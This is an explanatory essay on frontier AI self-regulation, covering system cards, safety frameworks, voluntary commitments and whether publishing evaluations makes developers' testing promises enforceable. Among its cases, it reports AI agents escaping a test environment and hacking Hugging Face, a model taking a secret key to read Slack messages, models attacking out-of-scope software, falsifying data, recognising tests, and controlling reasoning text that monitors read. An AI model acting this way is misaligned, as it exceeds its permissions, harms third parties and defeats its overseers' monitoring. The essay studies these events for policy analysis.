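# Self-regulation and transparency in frontier AI: are published evaluations the only enforceable check on developers?

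## What developers test, publish and promise

Under self-regulation, frontier AI developers set their own safety rules, run the tests and judge the results. These developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before selling a new model, they run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to misbehave, and whether its safeguards stop it from causing harm. They publish some of the results and make promises to governments and the public about how they will test.

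The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of self-regulation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built Astra and ran most of the tests. An advisory group inside the company then reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The account of that decision comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one in 2026 for Claude Opus 5, with sections on its risk assessment process and on external testing.

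A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given risk level. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model it placed at the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute required the developer to make. Four weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI promised in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test what the model could do. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's models or examines its safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra, and reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023.

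### One model from training to launch

Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI published dated notices about it before the launch as well as on the day.

Some safety evaluations start during reinforcement learning, the later part of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI measured how often Astra reasoned about how graders would score it, and how well it could control the wording of its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Astra's control increased as training continued. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct, and a model that can control its wording could in principle hide those signs. These measurements became public in September, with the launch.

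An accident made the training stage partly visible in the summer of 2026. In July, agents running on other, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools, with little or no human direction.) According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs, meant for future versions of Astra, and restarted a big one on 28 August. Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for the dates and scope of these pauses.

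OpenAI also used Astra internally as a coding agent before offering it to customers. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model this capable, even for internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, describes a "blocking" evaluation of Astra's behaviour, which the model had to pass before staff could use it. On 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The next day it announced this conclusion, the first test result on Astra to be made public, and paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

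OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from past internal coding sessions to estimate how Astra would behave when used by OpenAI staff. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The tasks, the simulator and the monitor all belonged to OpenAI, and outsiders learned of the exercise from the system card.

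Before the launch, OpenAI ran all three kinds of safety evaluation and brought in outside testers for each. The system card contains the following comparisons, among many others.

| Kind of evaluation | What the test measures | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Breaking into software of the sort OpenAI uses internally | OpenAI | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
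| Dangerous capability | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Irregular, a security company | 34 of 226 challenges | 86 of 226 challenges |
| Behaviour | Attacking an off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% of runs | 0% of runs |
| Behaviour | Falsifying data labels in a simulated research job | Apollo Research, an evaluator of deceptive behaviour | 36 of 100 runs | 17 of 10,000 runs |
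| Safeguards | Refusing disguised requests for hacking help | OpenAI | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Safeguards | Refusing harmful biology requests | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 66.2% | 82.9% |

Some of these comparisons favour the newer model. OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the disguised hacking requests to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was to be expected, as OpenAI acknowledges. Apollo had three days to test Astra and found that the model often said in its reasoning that it was probably being tested (in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting). This ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence in either direction about Astra's real inclinations.

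The outside testing also found misconduct that OpenAI's own test had not. OpenAI had placed forbidden targets beside nearly impossible hacking problems, and Astra never attacked them. AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted open-source software outside the scope of its task, using methods that included malicious code and fake identities. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, and that it could not yet tell how much this suspicion drove the behaviour.

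At this stage, the public sees only the developer's account of the testers' findings, published in the developer's own document. The testers see more, but they need the developer's consent for any access before release. Anthropic declined to give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although the two had worked together on earlier models.

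OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI published the system card the same day. Its chapter on safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which OpenAI withholds because parts of it could help attackers. On 9 September OpenAI added warnings to the card about how little an absence of observed failures proves, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. Readers can follow these changes in OpenAI's dated log, but they could not have found the faulty set-up from the published scores alone.

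### The published rule and the published result

Developers publish safety frameworks, which mostly describe what they say they will do about safety, and system cards, which mostly report what they have done and found.

Under OpenAI's rule, a model reaches the Critical level in hacking if it can, without human help, find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company must then have stronger safeguards in place during development and before release.

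On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Its own experts had set the model to attack a widely used browser and had supervised it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the real product's defences. Astra broke the official release after another 12 hours. Irregular's testers, by contrast, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of their seven hardest challenges. The threshold's wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is loose enough that a company could have argued either way on this evidence. OpenAI made the decision itself and chose the more serious label.

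An outsider who has both the rule and the result can check one against the other. If OpenAI had reported the browser attack and then classed Astra at a lower level, any informed reader could have asked why. Without the result, nobody outside the company would have known that a model was near the threshold, and readers would have had no standard for judging the result without the rule. But this check works only if the reported result is true and the rule came first. One biology test measures how well a model predicts the effects of changes to a protein. OpenAI set a provisional danger threshold of 0.60 for it after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. The company published the threshold and the score in the same document, so readers cannot confirm that it set the threshold before it knew the score.

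### From promises to lawsuits

In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report their systems' capabilities and limitations (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). More promises followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That September California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against catastrophes (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). California enacted a lighter law on frontier developers in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, took its final form in 2026. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In October eight states sued the company over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. On 16 November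 California sued OpenAI in what Reuters called the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

California's case against OpenAI largely concerns what the company said about its own testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. According to the complaint, as summarised in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is OpenAI's own count of losses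 of control, not of confirmed attacks. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open about them. A company spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), replied that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and had strengthened its safeguards. He added that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

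Regulators in older industries depend less on what companies choose to tell them. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation authorities may inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. They argue that without comparable information, governments cannot judge the risks of frontier AI for themselves. Such access would help with verification, which means establishing that a developer's claim about its conduct is true using evidence beyond the developer's word. Enforcement also requires a legal power to penalize a developer, or issue it an order, for breaking an obligation.

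## The argument that only published evaluations make promises enforceable

One argument about self-regulation holds that nobody can enforce a developer's promises about testing unless the developer publishes its safety evaluations. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers test their models in private, so outsiders cannot see whether a test took place or what it found.
2. If outsiders cannot observe a breach, they cannot punish it.
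3. Outsiders can observe a developer's testing only if the developer publishes its evaluations.
4. Publication is therefore the only enforceable check on developers' promises about testing.

"Publication" here means release to everyone, as with a system card. A developer that gives its results to a regulator in confidence has disclosed them without publishing them.

If punishment requires observation, and observation requires publication, then punishment requires publication, but publication may still not lead to punishment. Published evaluations would be an enforceable check only if they revealed breaches and somebody had the power to act on them.

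The claim that testing is hidden has good support. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, found that developers evaluate their leading models extensively but often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Some companies do let outside evaluators test a model before release, so testing is only partly hidden.

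### Who has argued for disclosure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had disagreed about the bill SB 1047. A few weeks after it was vetoed, they wrote TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), in which they called transparency "the key to making AI go well". Their main reason was that, in a democracy, the public cannot decide whether or how to regulate AI without knowing what companies are building. They wanted developers to announce when a model first shows a major new capability and to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow. Developers would also publish safety cases, which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. Outside scientists would read and criticise these documents, but no regulator would approve or reject them.

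Kokotajlo and Ball's fourth measure was legal protection for whistleblowers, which they considered essential for holding companies to the law and to their own commitments. An employee can observe testing even if the company publishes nothing, so the proposal did not rely on publication alone.

In its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* of July 2025, Anthropic proposed a law that would require large developers, including itself, to publish their safety frameworks, publish a system card with each new model, and certify that they were following their frameworks. Developers could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, if they briefly identified and justified each omission. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could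 seek civil penalties for material violations.

Anthropic explained in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that a law would stop developers from withdrawing disclosures they were then making voluntarily. It also expected that a ban on lying would make existing whistleblower protections apply. Anthropic presented the proposal as an interim step while the science of evaluation matures, and did not claim that publication is the only possible check. The proposal covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that act against the intentions of their developers and users. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers is doing what its user wants, so much of the danger that led OpenAI to place Astra at its Critical level would fall outside the proposal.

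*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends public disclosure together with third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents to government. It also says that in some cases it may be better to disclose information to a government agency or a certified auditor than to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked an expert group for advice in September 2024, and his office announced the final report on 17 June 2025 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025).

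They describe transparency as "a necessary but insufficient condition" for consumers to make informed decisions. This claim is about consumers' choices and does not support the premise that outsiders can observe testing only through publication. Their main evidence is that tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while the industry's own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. They conclude that companies can mislead the public even when evidence is available, and that independent bodies therefore need to check companies' claims.

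A 2026 proposal called total research transparency would make far more public than a system card does. Everyone could see nearly anything that a researcher inside an AI company can see, including training code and experimental results, and members of the public could pay to run their own experiments. The main exceptions are customers' data and a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The proposal is part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Governments would make and enforce the rules, and openness would let anyone check compliance. Its supporters accept that many of the companies' methods would leak to secret projects. They prefer full openness but do not regard it as the only way to verify compliance, and they also describe a more limited scheme in which auditors inspect research behind a security boundary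 and release redacted reports.

The closest published statement of the "only" claim is in *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article on Transformer, a site that covers AI. It calls transparency "the only viable check on AI companies' practices" in the absence of binding regulation. California and New York have since passed binding laws, so that condition no longer fully holds. The article also recommends whistleblower protection and mentions third-party audits as an alternative. Its conclusion treats the companies as unaccountable for their safety commitments and expresses the hope that society can at least understand the coming risks. Transformer defends publication as a means of scrutiny, but none of these proposals contains the full claim that publication is the only *enforceable* check.

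### Detection, verification and enforcement

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and a reader finds no such test in the latest system card. The reader has detected a possible breach, but the developer may have run the test and left it out of the card. Verifying the breach would require further evidence, such as computer logs or testimony from staff, and enforcing the promise would require a penalty or an order.

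Enforcement needs four things:

- A definite obligation. A developer cannot clearly break a promise to "take safety seriously", but it can break a promise to run a named test before release.
- Evidence of a breach, strong enough to convince whoever has to decide.
- A body entitled to act, such as a regulator, an attorney general or a court.
- A cost that matters to the developer, given what it gained from the breach.

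Publishing a safety framework can help make an obligation definite, and publishing results can provide evidence if the results are true, but neither gives anyone the authority to act. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer might create a clear risk by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, yet break no existing law. Many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, so an employee who reported that release might not be protected.

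Reputation can partly make up for the lack of an official enforcer. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) notes that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private incentives for firms to keep their contracts when no third party enforces them. A developer that customers catch cheating may lose future sales, which penalizes it without a court. This penalty works best when the customers are also the people at risk. A business that buys a model to write software may care a great deal about faulty code but much less about a skipped test for biological weapons risks, because that danger falls mostly on other people.

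### When a penalty deters

Whether a cost matters depends on simple arithmetic. Let *g* be what a developer gains by breaking a promise, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability that somebody detects the breach. Assume for now that every detected breach leads to the penalty. A developer that weighs only expected profit will keep its promise if

*p* × *F* > *g*.

Suppose skipping a test is worth $5 million to a developer, because it saves staff time and brings the launch forward. The figure is invented.

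| Penalty | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does skipping the test still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | Yes |
| $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| $50 million | 20% | $10 million | No |

If a developer gains $5 million by breaking a promise, a $1 million penalty will not deter it even when detection is certain, because it still keeps $4 million. Raising the penalty to $50 million deters it whenever the chance of detection is above 10%, which is the gain divided by the penalty.

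Publication makes breaches more likely to be detected. If it raises the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the expected penalty from a $50 million fine rises from $2.5 million to $10 million, which is enough to deter a breach whose gain falls between those amounts. A $1 million fine would not deter the same breach even if detection were certain. The case for publication is therefore strongest where the penalty is larger than the gain and most breaches go unnoticed.

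Developers do not always pay a penalty when a breach is detected. Suppose outsiders detect 20% of breaches, can prove half of those, and find an authority willing to pursue half of the cases they can prove. The developer's chance of paying is then 20% × 50% × 50%, or 5%. The expected penalty falls to $2.5 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable again. If no authority has the power to act, the developer faces no official penalty, however much it publishes.

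Details of a law can have the same effect. Anthropic's proposal includes a 30-day "right to cure". Such a right usually lets an offender avoid a penalty by fixing the violation in time. If it applied to a skipped test, a developer could run the test after someone noticed, pay no penalty and keep most of the benefit of an early launch. A developer that had published an invented score would find the violation harder to cure, because running the test later would not make the earlier statement honest.

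The gain may also be far larger than $5 million. If a month's delay would cost a developer $200 million in sales, a $50 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. An order to stop selling the model until the test is complete would work better, because its cost to the developer rises with the value of the sales.

### Why silence might count as bad news

According to an economic theory of voluntary disclosure, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that it has something unfavorable to hide. The theory goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and to work by Paul Milgrom in the same year. If it described AI developers well, outsiders could learn about unpublished results from a developer's silence, and governments would have less need to compel publication.

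Suppose every developer has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), each score is equally common, and developers can hide a score but cannot lie about it. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 3, so a developer with a 5 publishes to do better than that. The average among those still silent is now 2.5, which gives developers with a 4 or a 3 a reason to publish too. That leaves only scores of 1 and 2 hidden, with an average of 1.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, lets outsiders infer that anyone still silent has a 1.

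*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the idea with 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, a "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or hide it, but could not lie about it. A "receiver" then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts. But most senders with a 2 hid it, and this was their most profitable choice, because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number.

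Over 45 rounds, participants reached the predicted outcome only when they learned the true number after every round and took turns in both roles. Telling them the overall disclosure rates late in the session did not have the same effect. People who use AI models seldom get such prompt correction. A customer may use a model for months without learning about the test results its developer withheld. The size of the effect in a laboratory guessing game may not carry over to AI, but the experiment shows that people can fail to draw the right inference when information is withheld, even in a very simple setting.

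Several of the theory's other assumptions also fail for frontier AI.

*Outsiders can verify what the seller discloses.* The theory depends on this assumption because otherwise a seller with bad results could falsely report good ones. Readers of a system card usually cannot check its scores, as the index's findings on reproducibility show.

The argument assumes that disclosure does little harm. But a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help attackers, which was OpenAI's reason for withholding its longer report on Astra, and an account of test methods could help rivals. Because a developer may have an honest reason for staying silent, outsiders cannot simply assume the worst.

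*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents research that attributes some silence to uncertainty about what the audience wants. AI developers could face the same uncertainty, since a high score on a hacking test may alarm a regulator but attract a security company looking for a capable tool.

The assumption that matters most for promises to test is that everyone knows the seller has the information. Jin and colleagues cite 1985 work by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid gathering data on quality so that nobody can later ask them to disclose it. A developer that fears a bad result may likewise prefer not to run the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes the related case of tests that are sometimes inconclusive. Sellers announce good results and stay silent about bad ones, so buyers cannot distinguish a seller with a bad result from one whose test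 was inconclusive.

The same thing happens when some developers never test. Suppose that tests show 40 models to be safe and 20 to be dangerous, while developers leave another 30 untested. If developers publish only the safe results, 50 models have no published results. If untested models are safe as often as tested ones (two times in three), 20 of those 50 are safe. Outsiders can't tell which of the 50 were tested, so if they reason correctly, they will give each one a 40% chance of being safe, including the 20 that their developers know to be dangerous.

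According to research that Jin and colleagues review, a firm may withhold even good news, because publishing now would make its silence harder to explain when the news is bad. A firm may also stay quiet about risks for fear of lawsuits. A developer that reads California's complaint against OpenAI might decide to make fewer statements about its testing, an option that a legal duty to publish would remove.

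Selective publication raises a similar difficulty. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's low lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the customer has reason to wonder what the salesman left out. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the six most reassuring can truthfully say that it published evaluations. Readers can notice the gap only if they know beforehand which ten tests the developer planned, and they can learn this from a safety framework only if it is specific enough to list them.

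### Three imagined developers

Three imagined companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show where the premises hold. Each has promised to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. Alder runs the test and Birch skips it, but neither publishes anything. Cedar runs the test, gets an alarming result, and publishes a reassuring one instead.

| Developer | Has it kept its promise to test? | What outsiders see today | What a legal duty to publish would change |
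|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | Silence | Alder publishes its true result |
| Birch | No | Silence | Birch must run the test, admit that it did not, or lie |
| Cedar | Yes, but it lied about the result | A reassuring score | Very little, unless someone checks the score |

No one relying on public information can tell that Birch broke its promise and Alder kept its own. This case supports the argument best. A critic who punished silence would punish Alder as harshly as Birch.

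If the companies promise to publish as well as to test, Alder and Birch have both broken a promise, and anyone with an internet connection can see it. With most other safety promises, it takes an inspector to detect a breach. The value of a promise to publish depends on how precisely it states what a company must publish and when.

A legal duty to publish would also push Birch to run the test. Skipping a test may take only a manager's decision, but reporting one that never happened means inventing data, probably with the knowledge of several employees, any of whom might speak up. Under a law like the one Anthropic proposed, the report would also be a false statement that an attorney general could pursue. Even if nobody can check every score, Birch may decide that running the test is less risky than lying about it.

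Cedar is the hardest case for the premise that publication lets outsiders observe testing, because its readers see only a document. Bommasani and colleagues give a real parallel from the energy industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. More publication of the same kind would have given the public more misleading statements. Total research transparency would work better against Cedar, because outsiders could check the original records and repeat the experiment.

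People can also catch Cedar even if it doesn't publish every record. An employee could report it, or an investigator could obtain its files. Independent researchers could repeat the test on the released model, although Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit such research. An evaluator could also work inside the company. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR, an organisation that studies AI risks, placed a tester at Anthropic for three weeks. Victims sometimes notice too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) commented that the system had worked "only because multiple organizations happened to detect what was happening".

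Each of these routes lets outsiders observe testing, or its failures, without publication, contrary to the argument's premise. Publication still makes some of them more effective. If Cedar has published a score indicating that its model does not give dangerous help, a researcher who finds that it does has found a danger and also evidence against a specific claim.

### Necessary and sufficient

The claim that publication is *necessary* means that nobody can enforce a promise about testing without it, so one workable alternative is enough to refute the claim. If an inspector with a legal right to see Birch's records finds no test and fines the company, that enforces the promise even though Birch has published nothing. Aviation and financial regulators already have this kind of access.

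The tobacco case is another, less comforting counterexample. Litigation exposed what the companies had concealed, and in 1998 the four largest signed a settlement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the following 25 years at an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion. But the settlement came more than four decades after strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that timely enforcement requires publication wherever nobody has the power to inspect. That narrower claim is much easier to defend, although whistleblowers can act quickly too.

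Even where inspectors exist, there is a case for publishing evaluations as well. An agency may lack staff or expertise, or grow too friendly with the companies it oversees, and the public cannot judge an inspector's work if the findings stay secret. Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure in many cases, partly because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harm from technology, while governments have limited resources.

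Publication is *sufficient* if promises become enforceable once developers publish their evaluations. Cedar's false score is one counterexample. For another, suppose Birch publishes a truthful statement that it skipped its promised test. Everyone then knows about the breach without having to investigate. But Birch faces no consequences if the promise was voluntary, no law or contract gives anyone a claim, and customers keep buying.

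## What voluntary commitments bind developers to

Real developers have mostly made governments less definite promises than the imagined developer Birch, whose promise was specific enough to break. The main texts are the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. All three are voluntary, and none sets a penalty.

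### The texts

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. test their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, using outside testers as well as staff;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
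3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and on their safety evaluations;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

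The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they did not cover every model. As Wang, Huang and colleagues explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the July text applied to models more powerful than any then available, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that always trailed its rivals could keep releasing new models without being required to test them.

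Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and South Korea's Naver, signed the Seoul commitments. They agreed to assess their models for severe risks and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

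The Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out their commitments, unless publishing the information would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the fuller details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, as appropriate.

President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length:

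- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

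The Accord is a single page that creates no legal requirement and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing.

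The signatories wrote that these steps would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. But the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The Accord provides for some verification but no enforcement.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss the regulation of frontier models, and that the administration was keeping its rulebook for these companies private. The public therefore cannot tell whether a company has broken a rule in it.

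The "Paris call for AI safety and security", a newer pledge, goes further on disclosure. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed it alongside several governments in November 2026. They promised to permit some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed.

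The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that readers can compare models. The collection will include only non-sensitive information, a limit much like the Seoul exception. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

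### What would count as a breach

Most of these promises set a minimum that a company could clearly fail to meet, but beyond that the wording leaves a lot open to interpretation.

| Promise | A clear breach | What a company could do without clearly breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: test for named dangers, with outside testers | Release a covered model that no outsider has tested | Test briefly, or test for a related danger instead |
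| White House, 2023: reward outsiders who report flaws | Offer no rewards | Exclude the most serious kinds of flaw |
| White House, 2023: report safety evaluations publicly | Release a covered model with no report | Publish scores with little about the methods |
| Seoul, 2024: do not deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold | Admit that the risks exceed the threshold and release the model anyway | Set a high threshold, or judge its own safeguards adequate |
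| Accord, 2026: have an independent evaluator assess the controls | Hire no outside evaluator | Choose a lenient evaluator and give it a narrow task |

Companies had used some of this leeway within a year of the first commitments. The White House text lists self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something to test for. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024). Meta replied that it tested for the ability to hack autonomously, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication. Whether that test met the commitment depends on how strictly the text is read, and no official was responsible for deciding.

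The clause on rewards was even looser. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward programmes that excluded problems such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

The Seoul exception is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether withheld information is dangerous without seeing it. The exception has legitimate uses, and seems meant for documents like OpenAI's unpublished report on Astra's safeguards. But it doesn't require a signatory to list what it has left out or give its reasons, whereas Anthropic's proposed transparency law would. The exception can hardly cover whether a company ran a test. Disclosing that would give an attacker little help and would seldom reveal a trade secret, so a company that used the exception to hide a skipped test would be breaking its promise.

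Under the Seoul clause on thresholds, the developer itself chooses the threshold, measures the model and judges whether the safeguards are enough. Outsiders could show a breach if the developer published a result above its threshold and that threshold were more precise than the one for OpenAI's Critical level.

### Breaking, revising and reinterpreting

A developer breaks a commitment when it acts against the wording in force at the time. It revises the commitment when it changes the wording before acting, and reinterprets it when it keeps the wording but adopts a more convenient reading, as Meta arguably did with self-replication.

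Wang and colleagues found other cases in which companies interpreted the commitments in their own favour. Meta claimed to have met the commitment to share information with companies and governments by publishing material about its models, although the commitments treat public reporting separately. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but did not say that its programme covered its AI systems.

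A company can revise its own safety framework at any time, but it cannot rewrite a joint text alone. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that the policy would press competitors into similar promises and eventually inspire binding rules, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic* (2024). OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies.

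Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because its tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. It had not published the full definition of ASL-4 it originally promised.

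Anthropic told the newsletter Obsolete that its 2023 policy was "outdated", that an October 2024 revision had changed how its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) worked, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) argues that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level. Anthropic did not mention dropping the promise in its main list of policy changes, but it did in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

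Anthropic changed the rule before it released the model, so the timing makes this a revision. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise still lost what it offered, and had to read a marked-up document to find out.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

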